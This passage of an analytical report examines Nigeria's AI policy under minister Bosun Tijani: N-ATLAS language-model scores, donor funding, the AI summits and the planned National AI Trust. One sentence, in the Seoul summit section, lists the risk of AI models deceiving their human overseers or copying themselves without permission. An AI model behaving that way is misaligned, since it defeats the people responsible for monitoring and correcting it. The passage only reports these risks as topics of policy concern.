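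| Yoruba | 2.69 | 24.4 | 38.4 | 8 | 22 |

The fine-tuning clearly helped. N-ATLAS beat Llama 3 by 11 to 15 points in the three Nigerian languages, and its lead grew when the prompts for both models included a few worked examples. The English score also rose by eight points. Llama 3 could already handle English, so part of the gain probably came from training in following instructions rather than from improvement in the Nigerian languages.

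Awarri told TechCabal that its models were over 80% accurate across the supported languages, but did not name a task. When given worked examples, N-ATLAS scored 80.5% on sorting Hausa texts by topic but 39.4% on Yoruba reading comprehension. Awarri may have meant speech recognition, which neither outside test covered. Awarri's own human ratings are also hard to interpret. In Hausa, the model scored a perfect 5.00 for usefulness and 1.11 for bias and fairness, based on only 140 evaluations.

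On facts, N-ATLAS is far behind the best foreign models. Across the four Nigerian languages, including Pidgin, it averaged 9.2% against 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It matched Qwen3, a Chinese model about 30 times its size, and beat the French Mistral Large 3, more than 80 times its size. That is a good result for a small model, but too low to rely on for answers. Sunday Afariogun, Awarri's lead engineer, wants a farmer to be able to ask about planting maize in Hausa and get a spoken answer. The statistics test doesn't cover farming, but it suggests that N-ATLAS should look up such answers in a trusted source rather than produce them from memory.

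There is little sign that N-ATLAS is widely used. In August 2026, the model's page showed 259 downloads in the previous month, and its card still listed version 1.0. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because one copy can serve many people. Developers had also built 18 small demonstration apps on the model. The government's GovGuide assistant covers the same four languages and would be an obvious place to use N-ATLAS. Awarri isn't among GovGuide's named builders, but the assistant may still use the model. Awarri has also joined ATLAS Umoja AI, an initiative to share expertise and data on African languages, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.

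### Who pays for AI research and start-ups

Beyond the language model, Tijani's ministry has relied on many small funds, most of them with foreign money. NCAIR describes these funds together in its April 2026 review but often doesn't distinguish money announced from money spent.

| Programme | Payer | Amount | Recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Research Scheme | Government, through a NITDA scheme | Not in NCAIR's review | 45 researchers and start-ups | Support given, according to NCAIR |
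| AI Fund, September 2024 | Google, with NCAIR | 100 million naira, plus up to $3.5 million in cloud credits | 10 start-ups | Launched; no account of payments |
| Llama Impact Accelerator | Meta, with NITDA | $200,000 | 12 start-ups | Paid by November 2025 |
| Nigeria AI Collective | Luminate | $1.5 million | A network of researchers, companies and civil society groups | Provided, according to NCAIR |
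| AI skills and online safety | Google.org | $2.1 million | Local non-profits | Commitment |
| AI Scaling Hub | Gates Foundation, with the government | $7.5 million | Projects ready for wider use | Launched; no grants listed |
| UniPods | Government, with the United Nations Development Programme | More than 30 billion naira | Six centres at universities | Rollout under way; no account of spending |
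| Digital economy research clusters | Government, under Project BRIDGE | 12 billion naira | Six university clusters | Announced |

The research scheme is the closest of these to ordinary public funding for AI research, and the hardest to assess. NCAIR doesn't say who the 45 recipients were, how much each got or what they produced. Elsewhere it gives figures for AI research, but doesn't link them to the grants. It reports that Nigeria went from "zero to 20" peer-reviewed AI papers in 18 months, and that top conferences accepted more than 28. Its summary page lists "230+" under "AI Research".

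Google's start-up fund drew criticism for its size. Aiyegbusi and Ajala (2024), in *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators*, described it as offering money, mentorship and access to Google's tools. If the ten companies split the cash equally, each got 10 million naira, or roughly $7,000 at 2026 exchange rates. The cloud credits were potentially worth about 50 times the cash, but a company can spend them only with Google. The credits help a start-up that would have bought cloud services anyway, and give Google ten likely long-term customers.

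In his reply to the critics, Tijani pointed to a further $1.5 million from the foundation Luminate, Techeconomy reported. This is probably the same $1.5 million that NCAIR lists for the AI Collective. If so, it pays for a network that promotes research, training and ethical governance, and citing it doesn't answer the complaint that ten start-ups got too little. The "direct funding" Tijani reported in April 2024 was also $1.5 million, and Luminate was among the donors, so people adding up the announcements could easily count some of the money twice.

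Google has since committed larger sums to training. In *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, Olumide Balogun announced $2.1 million from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, for advanced AI skills and online safety, with recipients including the FATE Foundation and the CyberSafe Foundation. NCAIR credits Microsoft, which works on a larger scale, with training 350,000 Nigerians, half of the review's headline figure of "700K+" people, but does not give the cost.

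The AI Scaling Hub is meant to get promising AI projects into wider use with grants, technical help and mentoring, because many work in a trial but never reach a second hospital or school. The government and the Gates Foundation unveiled it together, and Lagos Business School runs it. Its $7.5 million is about twice the combined value of the Google and Meta start-up programmes, including their cloud credits. NCAIR listed the fund as launched in April 2026 but named no recipients, so the hub has no results to judge yet.

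The government has committed larger sums to two university programmes. NCAIR lists more than 30 billion naira (about $21 million) of public investment for UniPods, centres meant to turn research into products companies can sell. The research clusters are to get 12 billion naira (about $8.4 million) and involve up to 36 professors and more than 200 researchers. Both programmes also cover other fields, so probably only part of the money will go to AI.

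Tijani wrote in his foreword to NCAIR's review that not every activity the review describes should be attributed to the strategy.

### The choice of Awarri

Awarri was new to AI when the government made it a partner, and anonymous investors had funded its early growth. In Mugglehead's *Nigeria makes waves in the AI space with government-backed startup Awarri*, Ehia Erhaboh of the consulting firm AI in Nigeria defends Awarri by saying that OpenAI was also little known "about two years ago". The comparison is weak because by 2022 OpenAI had already released GPT-3, one of the most capable models of its time.

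In July 2024 Tijani defended Awarri by describing its work, which he said covered every stage from gathering data to creating models and building applications. He pointed to the 100 AI jobs it had started with in the Lagos suburb of Ikorodu. He also said he looked forward to seeing more companies in the field. In this defence he did not explain how the government picked Awarri over others such as Data Science Nigeria, which was already publishing award-winning research on language technology in 2024.

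The licence makes the choice more important. A public training programme helped find people to record their voices, and Awarri now helps decide who may use the result commercially. The terms of use do not specify how Awarri and the ministry would share any income. Publishing the contract would resolve much of this objection.

### Money, computing power and data

Tijani largely concedes that Nigeria depends on outsiders. Asked about funding at the GITEX technology fair in September 2025, he wondered where the government would find millions of dollars for AI and called this "the conflict we need to handle." He also said leaders like him were struggling with the cost of scientific expertise and with geopolitics. TechCabal reported that he now saw a mix of Nigerian development and open-source contributions as a possible way forward, with India as an example.

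This is a sensible retreat from his earlier view that only a national foundation model would be enough. Training a competitive model from scratch would cost far more than any fund in the table above, and the model would still have to learn Hausa from the same scarce text. Fine-tuning a foreign model lets Nigeria spend its money on recordings and local facts, which foreign companies are less likely to pay for.

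Computing power has been slower to arrive. At the 2024 workshop, Tijani said 21st Century Technologies would pay for a first set of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. Researchers, start-ups and government bodies would be able to use them at a data centre in Abuja run by Galaxy Backbone. In September 2025, Afariogun said that Nigeria had no data centres capable of large-scale AI training, and that the government and local providers would "need to step up". Either the processors hadn't arrived or there were too few of them for training on that scale.

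NCAIR answers with a list of private data centres, with more than $1.6 billion in investment. It gives costs for three of them, which total about $507 million: Kasi Cloud's campus in Lagos at $250 million, MTN's at $235 million and Equinix's at $22 million. Most data centres store files and run ordinary business software, so they add to AI capacity only if someone installs the right processors and researchers can afford to use them. Kasi Cloud's campus is the most relevant because it is planned for AI, with 100 megawatts of power.

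Data is still in short supply. The engineer Zainab Tairu told TechCabal that researchers "have to start from scratch" too often. Much of the data they need is spread across separate government bodies. Afolabi and colleagues had to draw on the National Population Commission, the National Bureau of Statistics and a national health survey for their Nigerian answers. In the draft AI strategy, the ministry proposes common data standards, which would make such records easier to combine but wouldn't oblige agencies to release them. Edo State has gone further with a platform that lets officials and residents query government data through an AI assistant. A federal version covering published statistics would raise few privacy concerns and would give N-ATLAS a source for facts it lacks.

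## Africa's part in governing AI: the international summits and the National AI Trust

Nigeria's language model is built on foreign ones, and the companies that make the most capable AI are all abroad, so decisions made in other countries shape much of what AI does in Nigeria. Tijani wants African governments to have a say in those decisions. He has argued for this in UN bodies and at the AI summits, intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023. At home, he is setting up a National AI Trust to guide how Nigeria adopts and invests in AI.

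### The AI summits

Tijani had been minister for less than three months when he represented Nigeria at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety* (2023). Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign the resulting declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It warns that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

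The signatories resolved to keep cooperating on these risks, support an international network of safety research and build policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration has no deadlines, budgets or penalties, so Nigeria took on no enforceable duty.

Tijani spoke mostly about development at Bletchley. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* quoted him as saying that AI offered "a historical opportunity to create ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence", though governments also had to ensure it was developed safely, ethically and inclusively. TheCable's *Nigeria joins $100 million global partnership to leverage AI for development* reported that he saw it as policymakers' duty to help Nigeria take part in "value creation from AI".

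The partnership in that headline was probably the summit's most tangible result for Nigeria. The partners, who included Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, planned to start with sub-Saharan Africa. Over five years, the money was to pay for postgraduate training, data that represents Africa accurately and help with AI governance. The ministry didn't say how much of the $100 million Nigeria would get.

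Nigeria also joined the main agreement of the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but Tijani may not have been there. The participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (UK government, 2024), includes Rwanda but no other African government. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) also omits Nigeria from its account of the main participants but includes it among the countries that adopted the ministers' statement. Seven other signatories, including Kenya and the Netherlands, are missing from the British list, so either countries could sign without a listed delegation or the list is incomplete. There appears to be no public record of Tijani speaking in Seoul.

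The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes extreme risks in more detail than the Bletchley text. It covers models that could deceive the humans overseeing them, copy themselves without permission, or help people make chemical or biological weapons. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* said the statement "lacked specificity".

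Some of the Seoul commitments have little relevance to Nigeria. Governments recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and nobody is developing one in Nigeria. They also recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of deploying and using such models. This applies to Nigeria, where people use foreign models every day, and the digital economy bill now before the National Assembly could provide such a framework.

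National leaders had agreed a separate text the day before. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists the European Union and ten countries, none of them African, as signatories.

Tijani attended the Paris summit in February 2025, and the ministry's *#WeekInReview* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of his visit. He told the BBC World Service that AI could raise productivity in Nigeria's main industries, and he spoke on a panel about linguistic diversity, where he could cite the Nigerian language model. On another panel he discussed the case for a unified African AI ecosystem. He then joined President Tinubu to meet Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The ministry's account presents that meeting as a highlight of the week and doesn't mention whether Nigeria signed the summit's closing statement.

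It is unclear whether Tijani attended the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, or what Nigeria signed there. No speech by him at that summit has been found.

### His posts at the United Nations

Tijani has had a more formal role in the UN system in 2026. He chairs the 2026 council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, according to his biography, *Commissioner — H.E. Dr ‘Bosun Tijani* (AI for Good Global Commission). The council oversees the agency between its full conferences. He also co-chairs an ITU advisory body on protecting submarine cables, which carry most of Africa's international internet traffic.

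The commission that published the biography is another ITU project. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the American software entrepreneur Marc Benioff chair it, and its more than 40 members include heads of state, ministers and company chiefs. In *Honourable Minister, Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Joins AI for Good Global Commission*, the ministry describes the commission's job as shaping a shared agenda for developing, governing and investing in AI. When he joined, Tijani said the benefits of AI must be "accessible to all countries and all people". The commission can recommend policies but can't require governments or companies to follow them.

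African governments are much better represented at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance than at the early AI summits. The UN's *Featured Attendees (2026)* lists Tijani and leaders or ministers from 15 other African countries, while only three African countries signed the Bletchley Declaration.

### What Tijani wants from richer countries

Tijani gave the fullest version of his argument to geopolitique.eu in October 2024. He said companies in the global North have worked on AI for years and already see the productivity gains, so the debate there has moved on to safety and ethics. Governments in the South haven't seen those gains, he said, and when they hear a discussion only about safety, they conclude it isn't about them and neither govern AI nor invest in it.

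Tijani also expects exclusion to produce bad rules. He disagreed with some ministers who told him that the EU's AI Act was good enough and only needed adapting, arguing that countries that copy it "miss out on the local nuances". He also said that if doctors and teachers aren't involved, the people writing the rules won't know what AI can and can't do in a Nigerian clinic or classroom.

A third loss is economic, because a country that only buys AI off the shelf can't make full use of its own information, such as decades of government data or the archives of the Nigerian Television Authority. Tijani wants Nigerians to have the skills to train models on this material themselves instead of sending it abroad. In a speech covered in Condia's *Africa can't afford to be left behind in AI* (2025), he warned against Africa being a "consumer-centric continent" that imports both its food and its innovation.

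The point about bad rules is the most convincing of these. A credit-scoring rule written for countries where nearly everyone has a bank account may work badly where many people don't. His claim that talk of safety puts off governments in the global South is harder to support. Condia counted 16 African countries with national AI strategies by mid-2025, and Rwanda had its policy months before Bletchley. The summits had also moved some way towards his position by the time of the interview, since the Seoul statement has separate sections on innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

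Tijani would rather have partnerships that train local people than compensation from richer countries. He also wants help showing governments what AI is worth to their economies. An interviewer raised the idea that the few countries producing AI should pay for others to regulate it, much as some people argue that rich countries should pay for climate damage. Tijani replied that southern governments will never make AI a priority if they regard it as charity, and will end up having to "beg northern countries to pay" for everything.

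Tijani does accept foreign money, through the Bletchley partnership and many donor-funded programmes in Nigeria. He seems to distinguish money that builds skills in Nigeria from money that pays for a finished foreign product. That distinction is reasonable, but compensation need not be charity. If a foreign company's model harms Nigerians, making the company pay would give it a reason to test the model better, and his answer doesn't address this.

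### Safety, access and catastrophic risk

Tijani told geopolitique.eu that nations "have to regulate" AI, but he would start from what AI can do for a country and work out the rules from there. On ethics, he wants African countries to unite behind UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, because it has already done much of the work. He met UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos the day after the Paris summit to discuss Nigeria's AI strategy.

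Tijani does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. Nigeria has signed two texts that present this as a serious possibility, and his ministry's draft strategy lists existential risk, but we can't infer from these documents how likely he thinks it is. The AI harms he has described himself are more ordinary. He worries that older Nigerians share AI-generated content on Facebook without recognising it, so he wants digital literacy campaigns on television and perhaps radio as well as online.

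Tijani describes AI safety as mainly a northern concern, which fits job losses better than the dangers named at Bletchley and Seoul. A pathogen designed with AI would not stay in the country where the model was built, and Nigeria would have less money than Britain or the United States to respond to it. An African minister could therefore argue for a bigger role in the safety debate to protect his own citizens, though Tijani has mostly argued for it on the grounds of development.

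### How much a seat at the table is worth

Even if African countries take part in international talks on AI, they may not be able to change much. The governments with the most influence over frontier AI are those that can regulate the companies building it or control the chips it runs on, and Nigeria can do neither. The agreements it has signed don't bind the stronger countries, and without an AI law of its own, which Ochube and others have called for, it has few ways to hold foreign companies to those agreements.

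Tijani partly accepts this, since he counts computing power and institutions among his five foundations for AI. Jeremiah reported that Tijani said in November 2026 that the government was setting up shared computing capacity for researchers. He had announced the first processors more than two years earlier.

He has also looked for computing power, both abroad and in Nigeria. At the first Global AI Summit on Africa, in Kigali in April 2025, he and the Gates Foundation discussed getting Nigerian AI hubs time on graphics processors in Switzerland, according to the ministry's April 2025 *#WeekInReview*. Later that week he visited the Egbin power plant near Lagos to see whether it could host a national data park, since the site has gas and water. Both efforts were exploratory, and there is no sign yet that either has produced computing capacity.

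African governments could get more influence by negotiating together. Tijani took part in a Kigali meeting of Smart Africa, an alliance of African states and technology companies, which resolved to set up an Africa AI Council. But on a panel in the same city, he warned against centralising Africa's AI work too much and called for a connected network with many centres. He had earlier complained of a "stark competition" over who would harmonise AI efforts in Africa, and suggested grouping the best experts by theme, wherever they live.

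Spreading the work across countries makes sense for research, because a laboratory in Kigali is unlikely to know what farmers in Kano need, but it works less well for bargaining. A company can ignore 20 sets of expert advice more easily than one set of conditions that 20 governments impose on their suppliers. Research could stay spread out while the governments agree on common terms for buying AI, but Tijani doesn't seem to have proposed that.

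A seat at the summits has brought Nigeria modest benefits that don't depend on power, and Nigeria gave up very little to get them. Bletchley gave it access to a funding partnership. The Seoul statement calls for safety tests that take account of different languages and cultures, which matters to people who use AI in Hausa or Yoruba.

### What the National AI Trust is for

The National AI Trust is Tijani's main attempt to build an AI institution in Nigeria. On 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, the ministry announced that the Federal Executive Council had approved the Trust, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Nigeria* lists the proposed members as ten AI experts, Tijani as communications minister, and the minister of science and technology. The Trust would raise resources, oversee and guide AI development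 in Nigeria, and see that investment goes to the most important parts of the economy.

Published descriptions of the Trust mention no power to fine companies or take products off the market, so it looks more like a steering body than a regulator. Someone will still have to divide oversight among the Trust, NITDA and the strategy's proposed regulator.

The National AI Trust could help government bodies coordinate. Eleanya (2026), in *Government data silos threaten Nigeria's AI ambitions*, warned that Nigeria's push to lead Africa in AI could struggle if these bodies keep working separately. A Trust with respected members might persuade them to share data, although the 2025 proposal gives seats to only two ministries.

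The first big design meeting took place in London in June 2026, 16 months after the cabinet's approval. Warwick Business School hosted the two-day event, where people from Microsoft, Goldman Sachs, Jaguar Land Rover and UNESCO joined Nigerian officials and academics. Meetings followed in Lagos on 29 July and Abuja on 4 August. Tijani opened the Abuja meeting, and NCAIR's director, Olubunmi Ajala, spoke on his behalf in Lagos.

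### The four design questions

CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* lists four questions that the Lagos and Abuja meetings worked through: what the Trust should change and how, what legal basis would let it outlast a change of government, who can fund it without compromising its independence, and who can legitimately choose its members.

The most urgent question about the Trust is its legal footing. CcHUB describes it as a body being established under a presidential directive. A later president could withdraw a directive or reverse a cabinet decision, whereas abolishing a body created by an act would need the National Assembly. Tijani said in London that the Trust will outlast the present government if it can "demonstrate impact and show its value". But it is not yet working, and has had no chance to build a record ahead of the presidential election due in early 2027.

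The Trust is supposed to both raise funds and provide oversight, and its most likely donors include technology companies whose products it would oversee. An endowment, or a cap on each donor's contribution, would reduce this conflict of interest. Government funding would avoid dependence on companies but give ministers power over the Trust.

Warwick Business School reported that the Trust would be separate from the government. Under the 2025 proposal, ministers would hold two of its 12 seats, which might help the Trust get its advice adopted. Its independence depends more on who appoints the ten experts, and whether a minister can dismiss them, than on those two seats. Neither point appears to be settled, and it is unclear whether the redesigned Trust will keep the ministers' seats.

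CcHUB leads the Trust's research and design, with support from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. Tijani co-founded CcHUB and is its former chief executive, according to the AI for Good commission's biography of him. No published criticism of CcHUB's role over its ties to Tijani has been found.

### Whether the Trust is the first of its kind

In London, Tijani said of the Trust, "This has never been done before," and the ministry repeats the line in *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*. The OECD's list also calls the Trust "first-of-its-kind" but doesn't compare it with anything.

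The broad idea isn't new. Since 2019, Egypt has had a National Council for Artificial Intelligence that brings together officials and outside experts. An AI Council of independent experts advised the British government from 2019 to 2023. At the London meeting, Warwick academics gave a presentation on comparative institutional design, which implies there are similar institutions to learn from.

Nigeria's National AI Trust may turn out to be unusual, because few national AI bodies, if any, raise their own money, steer investment and oversee the technology while sitting outside government. The Trust's design is not finished, so it is not yet clear whether it will do all of these things.

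Digital Policy Alert marked the Trust as "adopted" in February 2025 but as "under deliberation" in June 2026. After the Abuja meeting that August, CcHUB described it as still being set up. There is no public sign that the Trust has since acquired a founding law, named members or its own budget.
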